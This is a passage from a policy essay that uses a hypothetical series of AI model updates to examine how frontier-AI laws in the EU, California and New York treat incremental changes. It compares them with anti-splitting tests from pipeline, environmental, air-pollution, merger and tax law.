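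The words "any assessment" also limit the duty, because a developer that hasn't assessed M5's internal use arguably has nothing to summarise. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials may therefore learn from the summaries how a company judges its own risks, but not whether it judged them well.

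Developers do have some reason to be honest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew M4 had crossed the threshold could violate that ban by describing the model's risks as unchanged.

### A dangerous update between two reviews

If a regulator reviewed the developer every six months, M4 would be public for four months before the next review. Six-monthly Risk Reports leave the same gap.

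Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this problem. They would require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, the developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial additional risk of severe harm, whether it described that decision as a new model, an update or a new system. They consider it an advantage that "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

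This works well for a sudden jump. If an update raised M3's score from 62 to 75, the developer would have to disclose the decision even if it called the result "M3, revised". The developer would also have to disclose the decision if it left the weights unchanged but connected M3 to laboratory equipment that made the model much more dangerous.

M4 is a harder case because its score rises by only 4 points. The developer could argue that this is neither a substantial gain nor a substantial additional risk, and make the same argument about M5. M4's gain is 16 points when measured from M0's full assessment, but the proposal doesn't specify that starting point. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't need to define a new model, but they still need an earlier version for comparison. They acknowledge that detecting and measuring new capabilities will remain difficult. Choosing the baseline is a separate problem,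 which legislators could solve by counting gains from the last full assessment.

Disclosure may also be too weak. If the developer announces that M4 has crossed the threshold and releases it anyway, the public still faces the danger. A regulator would need the power to require stronger safeguards, or the developer would need a binding policy of its own.

California's summaries would help even less with M4. M3 is the first model in the series that SB 53 covers, so the developer might send its first summary in month 6 and its second in month 9, a month after M4's release. The second summary would concern use inside the company, whereas the danger from M4 might come from members of the public. The developer would have to publish a report at release only if M4 counted as substantially modified.

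If M4 then caused a serious incident, the developer would have to report it within 15 days, according to the Assembly's analysis. CSIS describes shorter deadlines in some frameworks, including 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Fast reporting can limit the damage but doesn't replace testing before release.

### The factual disagreements

The three positions rest partly on different beliefs about how AI development works.

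| Disputed fact | Favours separate decisions | Favours reviewing the series | Favours reviewing the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities grow | A few large jumps | Many small steps | Continuous change without clear releases |
| How well tests work | Cheap and thorough tests of each release | Tests that often miss small changes | Tests that miss risks from several models together |
| Where danger arises | Public use of one release | Abilities and faults inherited from earlier updates | The company's security, management and internal use |
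| What review costs | Long delays to useful updates | A few full assessments, with little delay | One company-wide review costs less than many model reviews |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models improved mostly in modest steps, while o1 brought a large improvement that cumulative compute would not have predicted. A sensible review scheme has to handle both kinds of improvement.

Tests are not yet good enough for reviewers to ignore a model's history. Better tests would strengthen the case for judging each release against a fixed threshold, but they would do much less to reveal a stolen training method or sabotage by an employee.

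The disagreement over burden should be the easiest to resolve, since developers already know how long their assessments take. They could record how many days each one added to a release, whether it delayed a safety fix and whether it found anything that the lighter check had missed. Microsoft's worries about burden would be much more persuasive if full assessments almost never found anything new, but the delay would be easier to justify if they regularly did.

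People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about policy, because some would accept more risk than others in return for faster access to useful models.

### Which mixed schemes are consistent

A regulator can combine the three approaches, for example by examining a company's procedures every six months and requiring tests of its releases. The European Commission's April 2025 draft also combined them. Providers would have assessed systemic risk separately for each distinct model, and a new version might have needed a fresh assessment, but they could have used one set of governance measures for all their models. This division is sensible because M0 and M5 may need different tests but can share a security team.

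SB 53 is also a mixed scheme. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes its duties as a safety framework for the whole enterprise, public reports on models and rolling summaries of internal risk. These duties are compatible, but a developer can fulfil all of them without ever adding up the changes from M0 to M5.

A review scheme is inconsistent if one part cancels another. A company-wide review in month 6 shouldn't excuse the developer from assessing M4 in month 8, and a lighter check shouldn't reset a cumulative trigger. If the developer may skip an assessment because M4 resembles M3, the cumulative trigger must override that exemption to have any effect.

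One consistent scheme for the M series would combine these rules:

- The developer gives every release a lighter check, and a named person approves it.
- A release needs a full assessment if it scores above a fixed limit, initially 60, or has gained at least 10 points since the last full assessment.
- The regulator reviews the developer every six months, including its internal use of models and its log of updates.

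M1 and M2 would need only lighter checks. M3 would need a full assessment before release because it scores 62 and has gained 12 points. If the assessors approved M3 and set the next limit at 64, M4 and M5 would also need full assessments. Both would need stronger safeguards as well because they are over the threshold. At six weeks each, the three assessments would take 18 weeks instead of 30 for every update.

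The fixed limit is essential here. Without it, assessing M3 would reset the count to 62, and neither M4 nor M5 would gain the 10 points needed for another assessment.

The scheme could also let developers release urgent safety fixes after a lighter check and finish any full assessment later. A developer might add new abilities to an update it calls a fix, so each fix's score should count towards the total like any other update's. If the lighter check shows a rise in dangerous capability, the developer should not be allowed to release the update early.

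## Legal tests for projects split to avoid review

A running total of changes is useful only if reviewers can tell which changes to count. Lawyers have argued about this kind of question for decades, because people who build roads, own factories or buy companies can also proceed in parts that are each too small to need review. Environmental law, air-pollution permits, merger control and tax law all have tests for deciding when nominally separate steps are one project. Most of these tests don't require proof that anyone meant to avoid review.

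Courts and agencies consider whether the parts need each other to work, whether somebody planned them together, how close together in time they came, and what the people behind them wanted to achieve.

### The independent utility test

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before approving it. An agency often begins with a short environmental assessment, and if it finds significant effects, it must write a much longer environmental impact statement. A company could avoid the longer study by dividing a large project into parts that each look harmless, a practice American lawyers call segmentation.

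An agency can usually review part of a project separately if that part has "substantial independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest. The part should also have "logical termini", or sensible end points, such as the cities at either end of a road. Courts also consider whether approving the part would rule out alternatives and whether it would commit federal money to related projects.

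The leading case on pipelines is *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Tennessee Gas owned a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, built in the 1950s with 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013, it added a parallel 30-inch pipe along the eastern part of the route in four projects.

| Project | Main dates | New pipe |
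|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 | About 130 miles, in eight sections |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Upgrade | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 | 40 miles, in five sections |
| MPP | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

The last three projects filled the gaps left by the first. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, reviewed each project separately and found that the Northeast Upgrade would have no significant environmental impact. Environmental groups objected that this project had cleared 265 acres of forest, but all four together had permanently cleared 628.

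FERC's main defence was that each project increased the pipeline's capacity and had its own contracts with customers. The court replied that, by this reasoning, Tennessee Gas could have submitted the pipeline in hundred-yard pieces, as long as it had a contract for each. FERC also argued that one end point was no more logical than another, but the court thought this would justify sections one foot long.

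The court then looked at how the parts worked together. The pipeline had no branches in this stretch, so all the gas passed through every new section, and no customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade alone. The finances were also connected. Tennessee Gas told FERC that the earlier project had made the later one much cheaper, and it based the price of the new capacity on the costs of both. It had also agreed to adjust one customer's rate if a suitable later project went ahead. The Northeast Upgrade added 636,000 units of daily capacity with 40 miles of pipe, about six times as much per mile as the 300 Line project, which had added 350,000 units with 130 miles.

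Timing supported the same conclusion. While FERC was reviewing the Northeast Upgrade, the first project was under construction and, for part of the review, applications for the other two were pending. The court said the timing would have favoured separate review if the first project had been in service for a decade.

Tennessee Gas said that when it started the first project it didn't know it was beginning a series. The court answered, "That may be so", but still found that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review, because the agency couldn't ignore the connections between the projects once they were plain and members of the public had pointed them out. The finding didn't depend on showing that either FERC or the company had acted in bad faith.

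In an earlier case about widening 16 miles of Interstate 270 near Washington, the same court allowed separate review. It reasoned that every part of a road network helps traffic on other parts, so if mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no road project would ever be independent. The pipeline was different because it was a single line with one entrance and one exit. Many projects fall between a road network and an unbranched pipe, and the term "independent utility" doesn't specify how much dependence is too much for separate review.

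D.C. Circuit Judge Brown agreed that FERC had neglected the projects' cumulative effects, but would not have ruled on segmentation. Several of the projects were already complete when the court ruled, so in her view the ruling could only lead to a more thorough study of their combined effects. She was also unhappy that the opponents had raised the point so late. In the law review article *Clogging the Pipeline*, Rigney (2015) goes further and calls the court's segmentation analysis improper. After a second ruling, FERC began to consider the timing and maturity of a company's other proposals as well as their independence, according to JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything*.

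### The effect of Seven County

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) has made NEPA challenges harder to win. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the federal agency responsible for railways for not properly studying the effects of other projects that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

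Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, write that courts must now give agencies substantial deference when reviewing environmental documents. They add that an agency now need not analyse upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place from the project under review, or outside the agency's control.

The second point doesn't seem to overturn the pipeline decision. Tennessee Gas's projects were next to each other and overlapped in time, and FERC had authority over all four. The railway case was about the effects of other projects, while a segmentation case is about whether the projects are separate. However, an agency that calls a project's parts "separate in time or place" can now expect a court to defer more to that judgement, so a borderline case that environmental groups might have won in 2014 could fail today.

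Lawyers disagree about how much the law has changed. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says the judgment mostly confirms earlier limits on the courts. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Judicial Review Under NEPA* (2025) expects courts to invalidate far fewer infrastructure approvals. Foley Hoag's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have “Substantial” Discretion* warns that reviews could become weaker as well as shorter.

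The pipeline judgment also relied on federal regulations from 1978 that required agencies to consider "connected actions" together. The White House council that wrote those regulations withdrew them in 2025. Independent utility is still a sensible way to decide what belongs in one review, but its legal basis is weaker than when the D.C. Circuit applied it.

### The EU rule against splitting

The EU also requires an environmental impact assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and its member states can use size thresholds to decide which projects qualify. If a road needs an assessment only when it is longer than five kilometres, a developer could try to avoid one by applying for several four-kilometre roads instead.

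In a 1999 case against Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted two complaints about the country's thresholds for requiring assessment, according to the environmental news service edie. The complaints were that developers could escape assessment by dividing their projects, and that a small project below the thresholds might seriously damage a sensitive place.

The best-known application is the CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008). Madrid was rebuilding almost all of its urban ring road, the M-30, and moving parts of it underground. The city council divided the scheme into 15 independent sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for road works longer than five kilometres. Only one of the 15 exceeded that limit, although the whole scheme was well over it. By some estimates, the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%.

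The city said it had never intended to prevent the directive from applying, and that every national authority that reviewed the projects had read the law the same way. It added that the works were meant to reduce congestion and accidents. The Court didn't examine the city's motives. It held that developers can't get around the purpose of the directive by splitting projects, and that projects likely to have significant effects when taken together must not all escape assessment. Any environmental benefits were irrelevant to whether the city had to carry out an assessment.

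The Court left the final decision on the facts to the Spanish judge. It told the judge to consider in particular how close together the projects were, how similar, and how they interacted. All 15 belonged to a larger scheme with its own name, "Madrid calle 30", which was useful evidence of common planning.

A project can be divided without anyone choosing to split it. A summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, describes a ruling about overhead power lines that cross a border. The directive required an assessment for high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometres, and the Court held that a country must assess such a line even if less than 15 kilometres of it lies on that country's territory. The border had divided the project, so a test based on the developer's intent would not have covered it.

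The Court has also allowed judges to consider finished work. Renewing an airport's operating permit is not a project if it involves no physical changes. But according to another summary on InforMEA, the national court may have to consider the cumulative effect of works carried out since the directive took effect when deciding whether the renewal is one stage in a longer approval process. Agence Europe's *Austrian environmental assessment threshold is set too high* reports that, in a dispute over Salzburg airport, the Court criticised a threshold based only on quantity and said that the effects of several projects may have to be counted together to prevent splitting.

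English judges have had to decide how far this rule extends. In the *Burridge* case of 2013, a developer wanted to build a plant to make gas from biomass and another, about a kilometre away, to burn the gas for heat and power, with an underground pipe connecting them. According to Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*, the Court of Appeal held that the two plants should have counted as one project. In *Larkfleet*, by contrast, the same court treated a relief road and a housing development as separate projects. Hawkins, in *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, explains that two schemes aren't a single project just because their effects add up. Developers can assess each scheme separately, provided that each assessment takes the combined effects into account, as the road's did.

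*Larkfleet* treats whether several works are one project as a separate question from whether a reviewer must add up their effects. A reviewer may have to add up the effects even when the works are separate projects.

The main weaknesses of the European rule are that its factors are vague and its remedy can come too late. Similarity, proximity and interaction are matters of degree, and the Court did not explain how to weigh them. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* points out that the Madrid ruling was of little use to the people who brought the case, because the road was almost complete when they won.

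### "Substantially related" changes under air-pollution law

Under a United States programme called New Source Review, the owner of a large source of air pollution, such as a refinery, needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase emissions. The owner first works out whether the project would cause a significant increase. If so, the owner adds up other increases and decreases at the site over a recent period of about five years to see whether the net increase is also significant. The project needs a major permit only if both increases are significant, and the permit usually requires better pollution controls.

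Suppose the threshold for a pollutant is 40 tons a year, and a factory installs a larger burner and a stronger fan that each add 25 tons. If they count as one project, they add 50 tons and exceed the threshold, but if they count as two, each stays below it. The five-year total doesn't trigger a review either, because it applies only to a project that exceeds the threshold in the first step.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has to define a project. The EPA (2009) adopted the interpretation that a company must combine the emissions from changes that are "substantially related". The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) confirmed this interpretation and explained how to apply it.

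Changes are likely to be substantially related if one depends on the other technically or economically. They may also be related if each could operate alone but would be much less useful without the other. Joint planning, such as a shared engineering study or investment programme, and the use of connected equipment are further evidence that changes are related. If a factory makes two products on separate lines that share no machinery, changes to one line will usually be separate from changes to the other.

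Making two changes close together, even on the same day, doesn't by itself make them one project. But the EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related. It counts from the date of each permit, or from the start of construction if there is no permit. It chose three years partly because companies tend to plan and finance work in cycles. One commenter had said that electricity companies schedule major turbine shutdowns every four to five years.

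A regulator can rebut the presumption with evidence that the company was carrying out one investment in phases that had a substantial economic relationship. The company's own capital plan could provide this evidence. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company chose the phases to avoid a permit, although the EPA says a long gap between phases makes a deliberate split less likely.

The case that shaped the policy involved 3M's research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota. 3M had conceived and funded many of the centre's research projects separately, but in a 1993 memorandum the EPA said it was appropriate to look at the centre's expected research as a whole, because all of it supported the plant's "overall basic purpose". The memorandum also suggested looking more closely at several small permit applications made within a short time, such as a year or 18 months.

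The EPA later decided that a common basic purpose was too broad a test. Almost everything a company does at a factory supports its aim of making a profit, so the test could combine any two investments. Under the current interpretation, two 3M experiments that shared no equipment and didn't depend on each other would probably count as separate projects. The EPA sees little change from its earlier practice, but it has clearly dropped one ground for combining projects.

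Soon after the 2009 decision, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the EPA to reconsider. It argued that the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change", so the EPA can't exclude a group of changes that would ordinarily count as one just because they aren't "substantially" related. It also said that the EPA hadn't shown any need for a new policy. In 2010 the EPA agreed with much of this and proposed to revoke the interpretation. In 2018 it reversed itself and brought the interpretation into effect, saying that unrelated changes made at different times and for different purposes were not one change in any ordinary sense. According to ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Completes Reconsideration of “Project Aggregation” Final Action*, the NRDC had also gone to court, where the case was on hold until the EPA finished its reconsideration.

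NRDC's legal argument is weaker than its practical one, because it is hard to see why two unrelated machines should count as one "change". But a company willing to wait can time its projects around the three-year presumption, and that company holds most of the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

The interpretation is still in place, but state and local agencies, which issue most major permits, can keep their own approach. In May 2024 the EPA proposed adding "substantially related" to the regulation. According to Sidley's *U.S. EPA Proposes Revisions to Project Emissions Accounting Under New Source Review*, the proposal would have defined a project as a single discrete change, or a group of such changes made at about the same time and substantially related to one another.

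The EPA (2025) withdrew this proposal in July of the following year. Trinity Consultants' *May 2024 Project Emissions Accounting Revisions Withdrawn* reports that one reason was that undefined terms such as "substantially related" could make permit decisions more uncertain. This criticism is awkward because the interpretation still in use relies on the same words. EPA's *Project Aggregation* page still listed the 2018 decision in August 2026. A newer proposal concerns when construction legally begins, and the changes listed in SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) don't include a new definition of "project".

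### The two-year rule for mergers

Companies planning a merger in the EU must notify the European Commission and wait for clearance if their turnover (annual sales) exceeds certain thresholds. A buyer could try to stay below the thresholds by purchasing a business in several pieces.

Under Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation, if the same parties make two or more of certain transactions within two years, the Commission treats them as a single concentration (the legal term for a merger or takeover) when it calculates turnover. This stops companies from evading control by splitting a transaction into smaller deals (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2025*, 2025).

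Under a simplified rule, a takeover needs clearance if the business being sold has a turnover above €250 million. Suppose a company buys a division with a turnover of €150 million from a rival, and 18 months later buys another of the same size. Each purchase is below the limit, but together they total €300 million. The companies must then notify the regulator of both purchases together, even though the first is already complete.

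To apply the rule, the Commission needs only the parties' names, the dates and the turnover. It doesn't have to ask whether the divisions work together or whether the buyer intended from the start to purchase both. This makes the rule the easiest of these tests to apply, but also the crudest. It can join two unrelated purchases, even in different industries, yet it misses a second purchase that the same buyer makes after 25 months, as well as a series of purchases from different sellers.

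A separate rule partly makes up for this by allowing several transactions to count as one concentration, whatever their dates, if they are interdependent and the same company or companies end up in control. The parties then need clearance before they carry out the first step. According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, the strongest evidence of interdependence is a contract that makes each deal conditional on the other. Without one, the Commission can consider whether the deals depend on each other economically, which usually requires them to take place at the same time.

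Transactions must be interdependent and lead to a common result to count as one concentration under EU merger rules. Willkie, a law firm, describes a judgment in which the Court held that interdependence alone isn't enough. In an exchange between two German energy companies, RWE took over most of E.ON's power generation, while E.ON took over networks and retail businesses from an RWE subsidiary. German municipal utilities complained that the European Commission was wrong to review the parts of one overall deal separately. The EU's General Court rejected the complaint in 2023 because, although the parts were linked, a different company gained control in each, so they were not one concentration.

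The utilities' complaint had some merit, because the exchange reshaped a whole market and each part made sense only with the other. A pipeline regulator using the independent utility test might well have examined both parts together. Under merger law, the Commission reviews each deal separately because the rules depend on who acquires control of what, but it can still consider the wider market in each review.

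India's competition authority referred to Europe's two-year period in an order about Piramal Enterprises and Shriram Transport Finance, treating transactions between the same parties within two years as potentially interconnected. According to the National Law Review, Indian law had no clear look-back period of its own. Companies there could reasonably complain that they learned of the two-year period only after making their transactions.

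### The three step-transaction tests

Tax law has a similar problem, because a taxpayer may take several steps to reach a result that would be taxed more if reached directly. Under the step-transaction doctrine, US courts can ignore the intermediate steps and tax the result. The Supreme Court explained in 1989, in a passage quoted by Asset Preservation, Inc., that linking interdependent steps lets tax liability rest on "a realistic view of the entire transaction". The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's simpler description of a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and makes unnecessary stops at B and C.

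Suppose each person can give any other person $20,000 a year without tax. A mother wants to give her son $40,000. She gives him $20,000 and gives the other $20,000 to his friend, who passes it on to him. A court might use any of three tests to decide whether she has really made one gift of $40,000.

- Under the binding-commitment test, the court combines the steps if the parties were under a legal obligation to complete the later ones when they took the first. The friend would have to have been bound to hand over the money.
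- Under the mutual-interdependence test, it combines them if one step would have been pointless without the others. The mother had no reason to give $20,000 to the friend unless he passed it on.
- Under the end-result test, it combines them if they were parts of a plan to reach a particular result from the start. The mother wanted her son to have $40,000.

The binding-commitment test is the strictest, and courts seldom use it. It gives taxpayers certainty because they can check their contracts to see whether it applies. But anyone who wants to avoid it can leave the later steps out of the contract. California Tax Lawyer (2002) reports that most courts found the test far too rigid, and that the Tax Court thought insisting on it would make the step transaction doctrine ineffective.

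The Tax Court applied two of the tests in *Klauer v. Commissioner* (2010). In January 2001, a family company agreed to give the Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, options to buy its land near Taos, New Mexico, in phases. The company sold each parcel for less than it said the parcel was worth, and the family claimed the difference as a charitable gift. The tax authority argued that the phases were one transaction and included no gift.

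According to Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the court treated the sales as separate, and the family kept its deductions. The trust had no legal obligation to buy all of the land, so there was no binding commitment. It could also have used any of the three options without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided, so the sales weren't interdependent. The trust eventually bought the whole property, as Wood LLP's *Don't Forget the Step Transaction Doctrine* points out, but this didn't prove that the parties had committed to a single sale in 2001.

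The end-result test depends more on what the parties intended. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), the owners of several McDonald's franchises exchanged their companies for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within about a year. If the sale had been part of the plan, the exchange would have been taxable. The court believed that the owners had originally meant to keep the shares, so it treated the sale as a separate event. A few years earlier, another federal court had treated a similar exchange and sale by other McDonald's franchisees as one transaction. Those franchisees had wanted cash all along, though no contract obliged them to sell.

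The end-result test requires proof of a plan, but not of a bad motive. In a judgment published by Tax Notes, a company argued that its genuine business purposes should have prevented the court from combining its steps, but the appeals court combined them anyway. A taxpayer can have a respectable reason for wanting the end result and still have taken the intermediate steps only to save tax.

Critics mainly complain that courts have three tests and no firm rule for choosing among them, so taxpayers may not be able to predict which test a court will use or what they will owe. The binding-commitment test would probably treat the mother's gift as two gifts, while the other two tests would treat it as one.

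### Function, planning, time and purpose

The tests overlap more than their names suggest. The table groups them by the evidence that matters most.

| Main evidence | Tests | What a decision-maker might look at |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Independent utility; interaction between projects in EU environmental law; technical or economic dependence under the EPA's test; mutual interdependence in tax | Shared equipment, flows between the parts, whether one part would be worth having without the others |
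| Shared planning | Binding commitment in tax; conditional deals in merger control; joint planning under the EPA's test | Contracts, investment plans, engineering studies |
| Time | Two-year rule for mergers; the EPA's three-year presumption | Dates of permits, purchases and construction |
| Purpose | End result in tax | Statements and conduct that reveal the intended outcome |

Functional evidence is often the easiest for an outsider to get, since anyone with a map could see that Tennessee Gas was filling gaps in one pipe. It is harder to interpret, because almost all parts of a business help one another to some degree. For this reason, the judges in the highway case and the EPA, when it rejected "overall basic purpose", had to set a limit.

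Fixed periods are easy to check, but the two rules treat steps taken within them differently. European merger control counts two deals within two years together, even if the companies show that the deals are unrelated, which makes it better at catching splits. Under the EPA's policy, two changes within three years may or may not be related, and only a longer gap creates a presumption that they are separate. This gives more protection to a company that happens to be making several improvements at once. In both systems, waiting until the period ends helps the company, but regulators can still treat the steps together if there is evidence of a link.

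Plans and purposes are harder to prove because the party under suspicion holds the best evidence. That is one reason to infer a common plan from how the parts fit together, as the D.C. Circuit did in the pipeline case, and also a reason to be careful about hindsight. The tax judges in *Klauer* asked what the parties had committed themselves to at the first sale, and didn't count the later purchases against them. The D.C. Circuit asked what FERC could see during the third project, when the pattern was already obvious. If it had asked what anyone knew when FERC approved the first project in May 2010, Tennessee Gas's statement that it hadn't planned a series might have decided the case.

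## Applying the splitting tests to a series of models

AI law has no equivalent of these tests. The EU's guidelines and Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all contain wording that makes some kinds of splitting harder, but none gives a way to decide whether several updates are one project. A reviewer who applies the tests to M0 to M5 is borrowing them from other fields, and no developer has to accept the result.

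Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids a company from splitting up its services to stay below the Act's size thresholds. The AI Act has no similar article for models.

### Existing wording that makes splitting harder

In the EU, M3 doesn't count as a new model just because M0's developer paid a contractor to produce it, since the European Commission's lifecycle rule covers hired work. An independent company falls under the one-third test instead, so how M3 is treated may depend on whether the company that made it was really acting for the developer. The Commission would decide that case by case.

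The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* usually uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. When a provider compares models, however, the word means a single version. The developer may therefore compare M1 with M0, but it can't use M0's full assessment to make M4 a safe reference model.

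The Code by Samwald and colleagues also requires signatories to act before a risk becomes unacceptable if they can reasonably foresee that it soon will. Suppose M3's developer has planned an update that should add another 4 points to its score of 62. The developer would have to address the risk expected at 66 before proceeding, even though M3 itself is below the threshold. This requirement helps more with a planned series of updates than with an unplanned one. The Code also lets a provider write one Model Report for several models if it can't explain the assessment of one without the others. That resembles the interdependence tests in tax and merger law, except that the provider may choose to write separate reports.

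In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", wording aimed at companies that divide work between them. Suppose M0's developer and a second company agree that the second company will make M1 to M3. Under California's definition, M3 could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, because neither company used more than 10^26 FLOP. In New York, officials could argue that the two companies are one person that used 1.04×10^26 FLOP. They would need evidence of coordination, so the argument would fail if the second company had downloaded M0 and improved it on its own.

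Both states also add up the revenue of related companies. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, is under its control, or has the same owner, directly or through intermediaries (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large developer can't avoid the $500 million revenue threshold by moving the M series into a small subsidiary. But the affiliate rule applies only to revenue, so it doesn't combine the computation that two subsidiaries use.

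New York could fill some of these gaps without new legislation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office in charge of the Act may adopt rules to implement it. The office might, for example, require developers to say whether they count changes from the previous release or from the last full assessment.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with modified models more directly. According to the California Assembly's analysis of one version, from 2027 a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would itself have been a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least the amount of computation set by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly enough to include giving a model tools, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. However, as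 with the EU's limit on "the modification", it is unclear whether a limit on "fine-tuning" applies to each round of training or to all rounds combined.

### The same models with two different histories

Suppose M0 to M5 were developed in one of two ways, with the same models, dates and scores in both.

In the planned version, the developer's board approves all five updates before M0's release. It sets aside 4×10^25 FLOP, fixes the release dates and chooses the abilities M5 should have. One team prepares the training data for the whole series.

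In the complaints version, the developer has no plans beyond M0. Customers complain about M0's handling of spreadsheets, and the developer makes M1. Later complaints about Japanese translation, long documents, slow programming and refusals to answer harmless chemistry questions lead to M2, M3, M4 and M5. Managers approve each update separately, and each update happens to raise the dangerous-capability score by 4 points.

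#### Function

Nearly every model has independent utility. Customers used M1 for two months before M2 was released, and they could have kept using it if M2 had never been built. The same is true of every release in both versions, so a reviewer who applied this test would never find that one project had been split. FERC made a similar argument when it said that each section of pipeline had its own customers. A developer could release a model after every day of training and still find a customer for each one.

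The answer changes if the reviewer asks whether M4 depends on M3. M4 consists of M3's weights after further training, so the developer couldn't have made M4 without M3. If technical dependence is enough, the two versions are one project. But then every fine-tune belongs to the same project as the model it came from, including one that a different company makes years later for another purpose. The EPA rejected "overall basic purpose" because it could combine almost anything, and the same objection applies to technical dependence.

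A more useful question is whether the update, rather than the resulting model, was worth its cost by itself. Suppose that in the planned version, much of M2's training taught the model a way of describing laboratory equipment that no product used until M4. M2's customers gained nothing from that training, and the developer paid for it only because M4 was coming. That would be good evidence of a single project, much as Tennessee Gas's earlier work made its later work cheaper. In the complaints version, each update solved a problem that customers already had.

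#### Planning

Evidence of joint planning clearly separates the two versions. The board's decision, the shared budget and the common training data link the planned updates, while the complaints version has five separate approvals, each with its own reason. A binding-commitment test would not group even the planned updates into one project, because a board can change its mind. It would do so only if the developer had promised the later models to someone, for instance in a contract to supply a customer with M5 by month 10.

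Real cases will often fall between these two versions. Suppose M1 and M2 were responses to complaints, but after M2 the developer noticed how quickly the model was improving and planned the next three updates together. A reviewer who followed the tax judges in *Klauer* would look for a commitment by the developer at M1 and find none. One who followed the pipeline decision would ask what was visible at the time of the later review, and could treat at least M3 to M5 as one project. The second approach suits safety review better because the purpose of safety review is to decide what to do about the next model.

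#### Time

All five updates came out within ten months, so a two-year window like the one in EU merger law would join them in both versions. It would also join nearly every commercial series. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months, and Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 in about a year. The window would be hard to evade, because a buyer of companies may be willing to wait 25 months between purchases, but few AI developers could wait that long between updates. However, falling within the window would be almost no evidence that updates had anything else in common.

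The EPA's three-year presumption wouldn't help either, because it leaves the question open for changes this close together.

A reviewer could also detect the growth in the M series with a much shorter window. Three consecutive updates are released over four months and together add 12 points, so a limit of 10 points over any four months would stop the series at M3. But the developer could then release updates every three months instead of every two. No four-month window would contain more than two updates, so the total would never exceed 8 points. Counting from the last full assessment avoids this weakness, because waiting doesn't remove earlier gains from the total.

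#### Purpose

Under the end-result test, the planned updates are one project because the developer intended to reach M5 from the beginning. The updates in the complaints version aren't one project, since nobody had M5 in mind when M1 came out.

Neither version is deliberate splitting as it stands. A developer may plan five releases because customers want improvements early, or because it learns from each release before making the next. Small steps can also be safer than a large one. To show deliberate splitting, a reviewer would need further evidence, such as a written instruction to the team to keep every gain below 5 points so that no update would need a full assessment.

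The table compares the results.

| Test | Planned version | Complaints version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utility of each model | Separate | Separate |
| Technical dependence on the earlier model | One project | One project |
| Joint planning | One project | Separate |
| Binding commitment | Separate, unless a contract covers later updates | Separate |
| Two-year window | One project | One project |
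| Three-year presumption | Undecided | Undecided |
| Intended end result | One project | Separate |

The two versions differ only in joint planning and the intended end result, and the developer holds most of the evidence of both. M4 scores 66 in either version and could do the same harm, which is a good reason to decide whether a new assessment is needed separately from whether a project has been split. The English court took a similar approach in *Larkfleet* when it separated cumulative effects from the definition of a project. M0's developer should assess M3 because the score has risen 12 points since the last full assessment, whatever the reasons for the increase.

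### When the answer changes a legal duty

Whether the updates are counted together or separately matters more if a downstream company makes them, because the company would become a provider under the one-third test only if they were counted together.

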